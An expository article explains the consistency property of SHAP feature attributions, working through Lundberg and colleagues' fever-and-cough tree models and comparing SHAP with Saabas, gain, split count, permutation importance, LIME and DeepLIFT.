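# The Consistency Property of SHAP Values and What It Guarantees

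## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine learning model by giving each input a positive or negative number that represents its share in the prediction. Lundberg and Lee, of the University of Washington, proposed it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). According to *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), people who work on explaining AI models now use it everywhere. Its arithmetic comes from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how the members of a group should share what they earn together.

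### The gap between a prediction and the average

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of features (input variables, such as a symptom or an income) and returns one number, such as a risk score or a price. The explained input, $x$, is the single case whose prediction someone wants to understand, such as one patient or loan applicant.

SHAP explains a prediction by comparing it with a base value, usually the model's average prediction, which is the best guess about a patient you know nothing about. If the average risk is 20 and the model gives this patient 80, SHAP divides the 60-point difference among the features. Each feature's attribution is its share of that difference, which can be positive or negative.

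The sign of a contribution matters because features can push a prediction in opposite directions. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with the example of a Titanic passenger. A simple classifier gives her a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female raised the estimate greatly, while travelling third class lowered it and being an adult lowered it slightly.

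In a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, each feature adds its own term regardless of the others, so the natural share of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, its weight times its difference from the average. Dividing the prediction is harder when the effect of one feature depends on another. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value leaves the result certain to be 1, so a method that hides one feature at a time gives neither value any importance, even though together they determine the result. The solution is to consider every subset of the features.

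### Coalitions and the Shapley formula

Shapley's 1953 paper is about cooperative games, which consist of a set of players and a rule that assigns a payoff to every group of them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day. The problem is to decide how much of the full staff's profit each employee should get, given the profit for every possible group of employees.

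When the thing to explain is a prediction, the features are the players. A coalition $S$ is a set of features that one treats as known, at the values they have in the explained input, while treating the rest as absent. The value function $v$ gives the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. With no features known, $v(\emptyset)$ is the base value. With the full set $N$ known, $v(N)$ is the prediction $f(x)$. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in the value function when $i$ joins:

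$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

A feature has one marginal contribution for each coalition of the other features, and these can differ widely. The Shapley value is a weighted average of them. With $d$ features in all, and $|S|$ for the number of features in $S$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The weights look arbitrary, but they have a simple reading, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, spell out. Shuffle the features into a random order and reveal them one at a time. The weight of $S$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. They can come in $|S|!$ orders, then comes $i$, then the remaining features in any of $(d-|S|-1)!$ orders, out of $d!$ orders altogether. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two single-feature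 coalitions has 1/6, and the pair has 1/3. So the same quantity is also

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features ahead of $i$ in order $\pi$. A SHAP value is a feature's marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which one can add the features.

The number of coalitions doubles with each new feature and passes a million at 20, roughly the point beyond which Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation infeasible. General-purpose software therefore estimates SHAP values from a sample of coalitions. For models built from decision trees, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents an exact algorithm that explains a prediction from 1,000 trees over 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

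### A worked example: fever and cough

The same 2018 paper contains a model small enough to work through by hand. Model A is a decision tree that outputs a patient's risk of some disease. The risk is 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The prediction to be explained is for a patient with both symptoms.

The value function has four values, one for each set of known features. With nothing known, the expected output is the average of 80, 0, 0 and 0, which is 20. If we know only that the patient has a fever, a cough is as likely as not, so the expected output is the average of 80 and 0, which is 40. Knowing only about the cough also gives 40, by the same reasoning. With both known, the output is 80.

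Two features can be added in two orders. If fever is added first, it raises the value from 20 to 40 and so contributes 20 points, and cough then raises it from 40 to 80 and contributes 40. If cough is added first, it contributes 20 points and fever contributes 40. Each symptom's average contribution is $(20 + 40)/2 = 30$, and the two attributions add up to the 60-point difference between the base value and the prediction.

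Two simpler ways of assigning credit give the wrong total here. Crediting each symptom with what it adds on its own gives $20 + 20 = 40$, which leaves 20 of the 60 points unassigned. Crediting each with what would be lost without it gives $40 + 40 = 80$, which is 20 too many. The 20 points the first method leaves out arise only when both symptoms occur together, and averaging over orders splits them evenly. The same procedure also fixes the "1 OR 1" case. If all inputs are equally likely, the base value is 3/4. Whichever value comes first adds 1/4 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/8 on average.

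These attributions describe one patient, and they change with the patient even though the model stays the same. Running the calculation for all four kinds of patient gives:

| Patient | Risk | Gap from base value | Fever feature | Cough feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | +60 | +30 | +30 |
| Fever, no cough | 0 | −20 | +10 | −30 |
| Cough, no fever | 0 | −20 | −30 | +10 |
| Neither | 0 | −20 | −10 | −10 |

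In the second row, revealing the fever first raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and then revealing that there is no cough lowers it to 0. In the other order, revealing that there is no cough lowers the risk from 20 to 0, and revealing the fever changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, fever gets +10 and cough gets −30, so a symptom the patient does not have can receive the attribution that is largest in magnitude.

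### Filling in absent features

Chen and colleagues point out that a machine learning model is not a cooperative game. It needs a value for every input, so Model A has no output for "fever yes, cough unknown". The 40 in the example came from averaging over patients, which required choosing which patients to include. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists the three most popular ways to make that choice.

- The conditional value function averages the model's output over cases that match the explained input on the known features: $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.
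- The marginal value function keeps the known features fixed and draws the absent ones from background data, meaning some chosen set or distribution of cases, regardless of what the known features are: $v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features.
- The baseline value function takes the absent features from one fixed reference case $x'$: $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$.

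In Model A, the conditional and marginal versions agree because fever and cough occur independently of each other. If instead half the patients have both symptoms and half have neither, the base value becomes 40. When the patient's fever is revealed, the conditional value rises to 80 because everyone with a fever also coughs. The marginal value stays at 40 because it still draws the cough from the whole population, half of whom cough. The baseline version with a healthy reference patient has a value of 0 until both symptoms are revealed, so its base value is 0 and each symptom gets 40. The same model and patient can therefore have different Shapley values, depending on the value function.

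The names vary from paper to paper. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) calls the marginal version "interventional", and Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call it "random baseline". The term SHAP is also used loosely. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional function, but because conditional expectations are hard to estimate, they suggested approximating them as if the features were independent. This in effect uses the marginal function, as does much of the standard software. Both conventions are still in use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) leaves out the marginal version, while *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) adopts it.

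### The methods SHAP set out to unify

Štrumbelj and Kononenko computed Shapley values for single predictions in 2010, seven years before SHAP was named. Lundberg and Lee added a claim about how many explanation methods are related. They first made it in a short 2016 paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, using the name "expectation Shapley values". Their 2017 paper extended the claim to six methods.

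Three of the six had no obvious link to game theory. LIME fits a linear model to the original model's behaviour near the input being explained. DeepLIFT works backwards through a neural network, comparing its activations with those for a reference input. Layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the reference activations set to zero. The other three explicitly used Shapley's formula. Shapley regression values require retraining the model on every subset of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's Shapley sampling values avoid retraining by averaging over substitute values for the absent features. Quantitative Input Influence, a broader framework for making algorithms transparent, includes a nearly identical sampling scheme.

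Lundberg and Lee observed that all six produce explanations of the same form,

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z'_i,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. They called these additive feature attribution methods. The methods disagree only about the numbers $\phi_i$, so the question becomes which numbers are the right ones, and Lundberg and Lee answered it by listing properties that a good set of attributions should have.

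### Properties of the division

Local accuracy means that the base value and the attributions add up to the prediction. In Model A, for example, $20 + 30 + 30 = 80$. Game theorists call this property efficiency.

Symmetry means that two features with identical marginal contributions get equal attributions. Fever and cough are interchangeable in Model A, so they must get equal attributions for a patient who has both.

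The dummy property gives an attribution of zero to a dummy feature, one whose value never changes the model's output. The Shapley formula, however, guarantees zero only for a feature that never changes the value function. Sundararajan and Najmi show that a feature the model ignores can still change that function in its conditional version.

Linearity means that if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. This makes it possible to explain a large collection of trees one tree at a time and add up the results.

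Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule with all four of these properties. Lundberg and Lee introduced missingness, which is not one of the four, to fit their additive form. It requires that a feature absent from the explained input ($x'_i = 0$, where $x'$ now records which features the explained input has) get an attribution of zero.

Missingness and the dummy property both attribute zero to a feature, but missingness applies when the feature's value is absent from the input, whereas the dummy property applies when the feature never affects the model's output. Suppose a hospital's model can take a blood test result. If this patient never had the test, missingness applies. If the result is on file but the model's output would be the same whatever it was, the test is a dummy feature. Neither property applies to a patient without a cough, because "no cough" is a known value and Model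 A depends on it, which is why the table shows −30. Missingness doesn't apply to an ordinary data table with every cell filled in.

The literature does not reliably distinguish missingness from the dummy property. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), a later paper on SHAP for tree models, uses "missingness" for features that have no effect on the value function, which is the dummy property. Sarpong and Commey use it for a feature whose value equals its value in the reference case.

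Lundberg and Lee based their argument on the properties of local accuracy, missingness, and consistency rather than on Shapley's own axioms. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context.

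## What the consistency property says

The third property of Lundberg and Lee compares the attributions that one feature gets in two different models. In their notation, a vector $z'$ of ones and zeros marks which features are present, and $h_x$ turns that vector into an input the model can take, with the absent features filled in somehow. The output is then $f_x(z') = f(h_x(z'))$. Write $z' \setminus i$ for the same vector with feature $i$ switched off, and let $\Delta_i f_x(z') = f_x(z') - f_x(z' \setminus i)$ be the difference that the feature makes to the output. An attribution method is consistent if, for any two models $f$ and $f'$,

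$$\Delta_i f'_x(z') \;\ge\; \Delta_i f_x(z') \quad \text{for all } z' \in \{0,1\}^d$$

implies $\phi_i(f', x) \ge \phi_i(f, x)$.

The function $f_x$ is the value function $v$, written for vectors instead of coalitions. If $z'$ already leaves $i$ out, both sides of the inequality are zero, so only the vectors that include $i$ matter. The condition then becomes

$$v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \;\ge\; v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}.$$

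Consistency means that if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in a second model as in the first, its attribution must also be at least as large in the second model.

### The parts of the definition

The two models can be a credit-scoring model before and after an update, or a decision tree and a neural network, as long as they take the same features. The input being explained must also be the same for both, so consistency can't be used to compare one patient's attributions with another's.

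The way of filling in absent features has to stay the same too, because changing the background data can change an attribution even if the model stays the same. In Model A, fever's SHAP value is 30 when fever and cough occur independently. If half the patients have both symptoms and half have neither, fever's contributions under the marginal value function are 0 and 40, so its SHAP value drops to 20.

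For Shapley values, the implication holds between any two value functions. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) states it in that general form, under the name "monotonicity". If the fill-in rule is fixed, a change in $v$ can be read as a change in the model. Keeping the rule fixed takes some care with tree models, because the fast algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues estimates conditional expectations from the number of training cases that went down each branch, so the tree in effect stores the background data. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the method implicitly assumes "the distribution generated by the tree". Two trees with different splits can therefore imply different distributions for the same patients.

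The condition covers all $2^{d-1}$ coalitions without feature $i$, which means two in the fever and cough example and 512 with ten features. If the inequality fails for any one of them, the property requires nothing. Lundberg and Lee also include coalitions containing features that the explained input lacks. In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a University of Amsterdam thesis, van Batenburg (2025) objects that those features are supposed to be irrelevant, so the condition should not depend on them. The repaired version checks only coalitions of features that are present, so it has fewer inequalities to satisfy and applies to more pairs of models. The two versions are the same for a data table with every cell filled.

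The conclusion is a weak inequality between signed numbers, so the attribution may rise or stay the same. An attribution that goes from −30 to −20 has risen, even though the feature now moves the prediction less. A method that gives every feature zero for every prediction would be consistent, but local accuracy rules it out. Swapping the two models shows that if all of a feature's contributions fall or stay the same, its attribution must not rise.

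### Why SHAP values satisfy it

The proof is short, because a SHAP value is an average of marginal contributions with fixed weights. Call the weight of coalition $S$ in the Shapley formula $w_S$. Then

$$\phi_i(v') - \phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S \Bigl( \bigl[v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S)\bigr] - \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr] \Bigr).$$

By assumption, the difference in the large brackets is never negative. The weights aren't negative either, so the sum is at least zero.

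*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls consistency a trivial consequence of the formula and describes it as very reasonable but not crucial. The proof gives slightly more than the definition requires. Every Shapley weight is positive, so if one contribution rises and none falls, the SHAP value strictly rises. The proof of consistency itself needs only fixed, non-negative weights, so many other averages are consistent too. It applies to exact SHAP values. Software that samples coalitions computes the sum with some error, which can hide a small rise in the contributions.

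If a feature's marginal contributions are the same in both models, the condition holds in both directions, so neither attribution can be smaller than the other and the two must be equal. Under any consistent method, a feature's attribution therefore depends only on its own marginal contributions. For example, adding 5 to every prediction raises the base value by 5 but leaves all the attributions unchanged.

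Van Batenburg credits this corollary to the game theorist H. Peyton Young. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, Young (1982) pointed out that it also follows from the dummy property and linearity. If a player makes the same contributions in two games, it contributes nothing in the game formed by subtracting one from the other. The dummy property gives the player a share of zero in that game, so by linearity its shares in the two original games are equal. Young considered the corollary much weaker than the two axioms together.

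### From Model A to Model B

Lundberg and colleagues compare Model A with Model B, which adds 10 points to the risk whenever the patient has a cough. In Model B, the risk is 90 with both symptoms, 10 with only a cough, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the base value is 25.

For the patient with both symptoms, knowing only about the fever gives an expected risk of 45, the average of 90 and 0. Knowing only about the cough gives 50, the average of 90 and 10. The marginal contributions are:

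| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cough, added first | 40 − 20 = 20 | 50 − 25 = 25 |
| Cough, added second | 80 − 40 = 40 | 90 − 45 = 45 |
| **SHAP value of cough** | **30** | **35** |
| Fever, added first | 40 − 20 = 20 | 45 − 25 = 20 |
| Fever, added second | 80 − 40 = 40 | 90 − 50 = 40 |
| **SHAP value of fever** | **30** | **30** |

Both of cough's contributions rise by 5, so consistency requires that its attribution not fall, and it rises from 30 to 35. Fever's contributions are unchanged, so by the corollary its attribution must stay at 30. The prediction rises by 10 points, but cough's attribution rises by only 5. The base value rises by the other 5, because half of all patients cough and so the average predicted risk also increases.

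For a patient who has a fever but no cough, the same edit lowers the cough feature's attribution from −30 to −35. Both models predict 0 for this patient. Learning that there is no cough lowers the expected risk by 20 or 40 points in Model A, depending on the order in which the features are revealed, and by 25 or 45 in Model B, because the expected risk starts higher in Model B.

Consistency requires this, since both contributions fell. But it doesn't fit the looser wording in the 2018 paper, where Lundberg and colleagues write that giving a feature "a larger impact" never decreases its attribution. Cough has a larger impact in Model B in any ordinary sense, yet its attribution for this patient went down. The looser wording is correct only if "larger impact" means larger signed contributions for the input being explained.

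### Changes that consistency leaves open

Suppose a simple score adds 10 points for each of two symptoms, and we compare a patient who has both with a healthy patient. Each symptom contributes 10 points whether it is added first or second, so its SHAP value, the average of the two contributions, is 10. Now suppose a new score gives 30 points for the two symptoms together and nothing for either alone. Each symptom then contributes 0 when added first and 30 when added second, and its SHAP value rises to 15. If the new score gives only 15 points for the combination, the contributions are 0 and 15, and the SHAP value falls to 7.5.

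Consistency allows both outcomes, because in each case one contribution fell while the other rose. The Shapley formula's result comes from its weights. A method that weighted the first contribution by 0.8 and the second by 0.2 would also be consistent, but for the change to (0, 30) it would lower the attribution from 10 to 6, where SHAP raises it to 15. Two consistent methods can therefore give opposite results about whether a feature has become more important.

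How often this happens depends on the model. In a linear model with the marginal value function, a feature contributes the same amount to every coalition. Any change in its weight therefore shifts all of its contributions in the same direction, so consistency always applies. The same is true of an edit that adds a separate term for one feature, as in the step from Model A to Model B.

Retraining a tree ensemble or a neural network rarely moves all of a feature's contributions in the same direction. The training algorithm adjusts the whole function to fit the data, and predictions for common kinds of patient have to stay roughly where they were. If the new model adds more points for a combination of symptoms, it usually has to add fewer for each symptom alone, or its predictions for patients with both would be too high. Suppose a score changes from 10 points per symptom to 20 points only when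 both are present. It still predicts 20 for a patient with both, but each symptom's contribution falls from 10 to 0 when the other is absent and rises from 10 to 20 when the other is present. With ten features, consistency applies to a feature only if all 512 such comparisons point the same way.

### Young's problem of sharing costs

The property comes from Young's work on cooperative games, where he called it strong monotonicity. Van Batenburg proved that the repaired form of consistency is equivalent to strong monotonicity. A cooperative game assigns zero to the empty coalition, so one first subtracts the base value from $v$, which leaves every marginal contribution unchanged.

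Young was interested in how to divide shared costs. In *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982) studied 18 Swedish municipalities, treated as six groups, that could share a water supply costing 83.82 million kronor. Participants in such a project usually agree on a method of division before construction but learn the final cost only afterwards. The method should therefore ensure that nobody's bill goes down if the total goes up.

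Two established methods failed that test when the researchers added a cost overrun of 4 million kronor. The "separable costs-remaining benefits" method, which planners in the United States used for reservoirs, cut the bill of the group made up of Kävlinge and Lomma by 160,000 kronor. The nucleolus, a solution from game theory, cut the same group's bill by about 490,000 kronor, according to Young (1985) in *Cost Allocation*.

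The Shapley value passed because it splits any overrun equally. But Young and his colleagues questioned why participants with very different stakes should share unforeseen costs equally. They also found that, under the Shapley value, three neighbouring groups would together pay 430,000 kronor more than they would for a system of their own.

An overrun changes only the cost of the full project. Young observed in *Cost Allocation* that over time the costs of some coalitions will probably rise while those of others fall, and he looked for a condition that allows for this. His example was a firm that divides its overheads among its divisions. Suppose a manager becomes more efficient, so that her division adds no more than before to the cost of any group of divisions, whatever the others do. If her division is then charged more, she is penalized for saving money. Strong monotonicity rules out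 such "perverse incentives", and Young proved that the Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient rule that satisfies it. *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), his published article on the theorem, recommends the Shapley value for applications in which the underlying game changes.

Consistency matters in machine learning because companies and hospitals update their models and want to compare the explanations before and after. The other motive for the property, incentives, does not carry over, because an input feature such as a fever does not respond to them.

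Lundberg and Lee's new name for the property was awkward because "consistency" already had a meaning in game theory. There, a division is consistent if any subgroup that reconsidered how to split its members' combined share would arrive at the same split. Young's chapter treats monotonicity and consistency as separate principles. The nucleolus is consistent in the game-theoretic sense, even though it can lower someone's bill when the total cost rises.

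### Properties that are easy to confuse with consistency

Demand monotonicity keeps the model fixed and changes the explained input. Under Sundararajan and Najmi's definition, if a model's output never falls when a feature's value rises, then raising that value while holding everything else fixed must not lower the feature's attribution. The name comes from cost sharing, where the feature's value corresponds to how much of a service a customer demands. In Model A, the cough feature's attribution for a patient with a fever rises from −30 without a cough to +30 with one, which satisfies demand monotonicity. Shapley values always have this property when computed with a baseline value function, but they can violate it when computed with a conditional one.

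Sundararajan and Najmi also use Young's term "strong monotonicity" for a different condition, which compares two models whose outputs never fall as a feature rises. If the second model's slope in that feature is at least as steep everywhere, the feature's attribution in the second model must be at least as large in magnitude. This condition is about the model itself, whereas Young's version, applied to SHAP, is about the value function. Measuring by magnitude also makes the example of the patient without a cough less puzzling, since −35 has a larger magnitude than −30.

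Whether a model is monotone in a feature doesn't depend on the method used to explain it. For example, a lender might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) calls this individual monotonicity and distinguishes it from the demand monotonicity of attributions. Consistency doesn't require the models it compares to be monotone. Attributions can also be negative when a model is monotone. In Model A, having a cough never lowers the risk, but the cough feature gets −30 for some patients.

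Game theorists also use a weaker condition called coalitional monotonicity. Under this condition, which Izquierdo and Rafels describe in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, no member of a coalition may receive less when that coalition becomes worth more and all others stay the same. Strong monotonicity implies this because the change raises one marginal contribution of each member and leaves the member's other contributions unchanged.

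Coalitional monotonicity does not imply strong monotonicity. Splitting the total equally is coalitionally monotonic, but it gives each symptom 30 points in Model A and 32.5 in Model B. Fever's share changes although its contributions do not, which violates strong monotonicity. Even the weaker condition is restrictive in cost sharing. Young proved that with five or more players, no coalitionally monotonic rule always leaves every group at least as well off as it would be on its own, even when some division would do so. Izquierdo and Rafels show that this is also true with four players.

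Consistency is probably most often confused with stability, which means that repeating the process gives similar explanations. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) uses "consistent" in this sense, for agreement among the explanations of similar models. Lundberg and Lee's consistency property doesn't limit how far attributions can move when a model changes. It only restricts the direction in which a feature's attribution can move, and only when all of that feature's contributions move the same way.

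SHAP attributions can vary for several reasons. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the randomness of the explainer from real differences between models. Popular estimators can return different attributions for the same model and input because they draw different background samples. Retraining can produce a model that behaves differently, in which case exact SHAP values should differ too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes models of different types that make equivalent predictions but get different attributions. Advice to a rejected applicant about what to change would then depend on which type of model the lender chose.

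Retraining alone can change SHAP rankings substantially. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same data with different random seeds, explained them on the same test cases, and found unstable SHAP rankings for 23% of feature pairs. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the five highest-ranked of 47 features across retraining runs, using an overlap measure that ranges from 0 (no shared features) to 1 (identical sets). Average overlap was 0.80 for gradient-boosted trees but only 0.38 for a basic neural network. Between different kinds of model with accuracies within four percentage points of each other, it was 0.44.

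## Importance measures that break the property

Before SHAP, software for tree models already scored features, mostly by methods that use the tree's structure. Lundberg and colleagues built Models A and B to show that three of these methods violate consistency. Cough contributes more to every coalition in Model B than in Model A, yet all three methods score it lower in Model B.

### Three scores calculated from a tree's splits

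A decision tree sorts cases through a series of splits, the first of which is called the root. In Model A, the root separates patients with a fever from those without, and the next level separates both groups by cough. Model B has cough at the root and fever below it, because the training algorithm starts with whichever split reduces the error most. In Model B, a first split on cough reduces the mean squared error by 625, while a first split on fever reduces it by only 400. In Model A, either split reduces it by 400.

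The Saabas method, which Ando Saabas described in a 2014 blog post, explains a single prediction. It follows the input down the tree, records the average output of the training cases at each node, and assigns each change in the average to the feature at that split. For a patient with both symptoms, the average in Model A goes from 20 at the root to 40 among patients with a fever, and then to 80, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. In Model B, the average goes from 25 to 50 among patients with a cough, and then to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40.

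Gain measures a feature's importance over a whole dataset by adding up how much the feature's splits reduce the model's error, here the mean squared error from predicting each group's average. Lundberg and colleagues assume that every prediction is exactly right. Without any splits, Model A's error is 1,200, because three of the four risks are 20 points from the average and the other is 60 points away. After the split on fever, error remains only among patients with a fever, whose risks of 0 and 80 are both 40 points from their average. They make up half the patients, so the remaining error is $40^2/2 = 800$. Fever's gain is therefore 400, and the splits on cough remove the other 800.

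Model B starts with an error of 1,425. Patients with a cough have risks of 10 and 90, again 40 points from their average, so the split on cough leaves an error of 800. Cough's gain is 625 and fever's is 800.

Split count is the number of times the tree splits on a feature. Model A has one split on fever and two on cough, and Model B has the reverse. In each tree, one of the lower splits separates two groups whose risks both appear as 0 in the diagram. Lundberg and colleagues explain that they rounded off small differences in risk, and that these differences kept the training algorithm from removing the splits. Without these splits, each feature would have a count of 1 in both trees. The drop in cough's count therefore comes from a split that barely affects the predictions.

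| | Cough in A | Cough in B | Fever in A | Fever in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| Gain | 800 | 625 | 400 | 800 |
| Split count | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SHAP value | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 |

Fever's contributions are the same in both models, but all three tree-based scores double.

The formal definition of consistency covers only the Saabas method and SHAP, because it concerns attributions for a single input. For gain and split count, Lundberg and colleagues use the looser idea that a feature's score should not drop when the model relies more on that feature.

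### How position in the tree changes the score

Cough contributes 5 points more in Model B than in Model A whichever symptom comes first, but the Saabas method uses only the order in which the tree splits on them. Cough is the second split in Model A, where it gets 40, and the first in Model B, where it gets 25. Putting fever at the root of Model B's tree would leave its predictions unchanged but raise cough's Saabas value to 45 and its gain to 1,025. SHAP values avoid this problem by averaging over both orders with weights that don't depend on the tree.

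Here too, the result depends on how the training algorithm broke the tie in Model A. If it had put cough at the root of that tree as well, cough's Saabas value would have risen from 20 to 25 and its gain from 400 to 625, and neither measure would have shown a violation.

The effect grows with the depth of the tree. *Explainable AI for Trees* examines trees that represent multi-way AND functions, where the output is high only if several features are all present. The features all play the same role, but the Saabas method gives much less credit to those near the root. Suppose ten symptoms each occur independently in half of patients, and a risk score is 1,024 for patients who have all ten and 0 for everyone else. For a patient with all ten, the average score is 1 at the root and doubles at every split, so the Saabas method gives the first symptom 1 point and the last 512. SHAP gives each of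 them 102.3. As the paper points out, the features near the root are probably the most important, since the training algorithm chose them first.

Gain has the same problem because it is closely related to the Saabas method. Sun (2022), in *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees*, proved that you can calculate a feature's total gain in a tree by multiplying its Saabas-type attribution for each training case by the value the tree was trained to predict, then adding up the products. In Model A, cough has a Saabas value of 40 for the patient with both symptoms, whose risk is 80. The other three patients have a risk of 0, so they add nothing. Averaged over the four patients, this gives $40 \times 80 / 4 = 800$, which is cough's gain.

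Averaging over many trees reduces the bias. *Explainable AI for Trees* proves that Saabas values equal SHAP values when the features are binary and the ensemble has infinitely many fully grown trees that split at random, because every order of features then comes up equally often. Real ensembles have a finite number of trees, and their training algorithms don't choose splits at random.

Even SHAP values can depend on the structure of the tree if the software uses the tree's own case counts to fill in absent features. Filom's *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* presents two decision trees that compute the same function but get different feature rankings from this version of SHAP. Attributions based on the marginal value function avoid this problem because they depend only on the function the tree computes.

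### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error increases when a feature's values are shuffled among the cases in a test set. The method needs only the model's predictions, so a feature's position in the tree is irrelevant. In the fever and cough example, shuffling cough raises the mean squared error by an average of 1,600 in Model A and 2,050 in Model B. Fever's score is 1,600 in both models. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that, of the methods they consider, only permutation and SHAP are consistent.

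Permutation importance is consistent if every prediction is exactly right, as in the paper's example. The score is then the average squared change in the output when a patient's value is swapped for another patient's, and it can't fall if all of those changes get larger. But real models make mistakes. Suppose half of all patients have a headache, which actually lowers their risk by 10 points, but a model adds 10 points for it. Shuffling the headache feature reduces the mean squared error from 200 to 150, so its permutation importance is −50. If a new version of the model adds 20 points, it relies on headaches twice as much, but the score falls to −100 because permutation importance measures how much a feature helps the model's accuracy, not how much the model uses it.

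Permutation importance is consistent, but it isn't necessarily the best choice for finding relevant features. *Explainable AI for Trees* reports a simulation with 200 features, only some of which affected the outcome. Average SHAP magnitudes identified the relevant features better than gain or permutation did. The paper suggests that SHAP did better than gain because it is consistent, and better than permutation because it accounts for complex interactions. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

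### LIME and DeepLIFT

Lundberg and Lee also criticized two methods that are not specific to trees. They relied on the theorem that only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency together. All the methods they discuss satisfy missingness, so any method whose values differ from the Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency, or both. Small examples show both kinds of failure without the theorem.

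LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for different combinations of present and absent features, using heuristically chosen weights that favor combinations close to the explained input. In Model A, the outputs are 20 with no symptoms known, 40 with either one, and 80 with both. No linear model fits all four. With equal weights and no complexity penalty, the best fit has a base value of 15 and gives each symptom 30, for a total of 75 instead of 80. This violates local accuracy but not consistency, because each attribution is still a fixed-weight average of the feature's contributions.

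Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make this regression return Shapley values. With $d$ features, a coalition $S$ has the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the base value and the prediction exactly. This method is called Kernel SHAP.

DeepLIFT satisfies local accuracy, so Lundberg and Lee concluded that it must violate consistency. A network with a single unit can show this. Suppose the unit adds 20 points for a fever and 10 for a cough, subtracts 10, and outputs the total, or 0 if it is negative. The output is 20 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for a healthy reference patient. DeepLIFT's basic rule divides the 20-point difference in proportion to the points each symptom adds, so cough gets a third of it, or 6.7. Now suppose a fever adds only 10 points. The output for the same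 patient falls to 10, and cough gets half of that, or 5.

In both versions, cough adds nothing on its own and 10 points when the patient also has a fever. Consistency therefore requires cough to have the same attribution in both, but DeepLIFT's attribution falls from 6.7 to 5. The Shapley value is 5 in both.

### From comparing models to comparing features

Lundberg and colleagues believe that inconsistency also makes it impossible to reliably compare the scores of two features in the same model. Their argument has four steps:

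1. Comparing two features' scores is useful only if the feature with the higher score is reliably the more important one.
2. If a method is inconsistent, a feature's score can fall when the feature becomes more important.
3. A feature with a high score might therefore be less important than one with a lower score.
4. So scores from an inconsistent method can't be reliably compared.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2, because step 2 is about one feature in two models, while step 3 is about two features in one model. For example, suppose we divide each SHAP value by the sum of all the SHAP values' magnitudes and report the result as a percentage. The features stay in the same order, so comparisons within a model are just as reliable as with the original values. But the percentages are inconsistent. Fever's share falls from 50% in Model A to 46% in Model B, even though its contributions are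 the same.

Consistency isn't enough to make comparisons reliable either. A method could always add features in alphabetical order, so that cough comes before fever in every model. It would be consistent because the order never changes, and it would also satisfy local accuracy. But in Model B it would give cough 25 and fever 40, the same ranking that Lundberg and colleagues criticize in the Saabas method.

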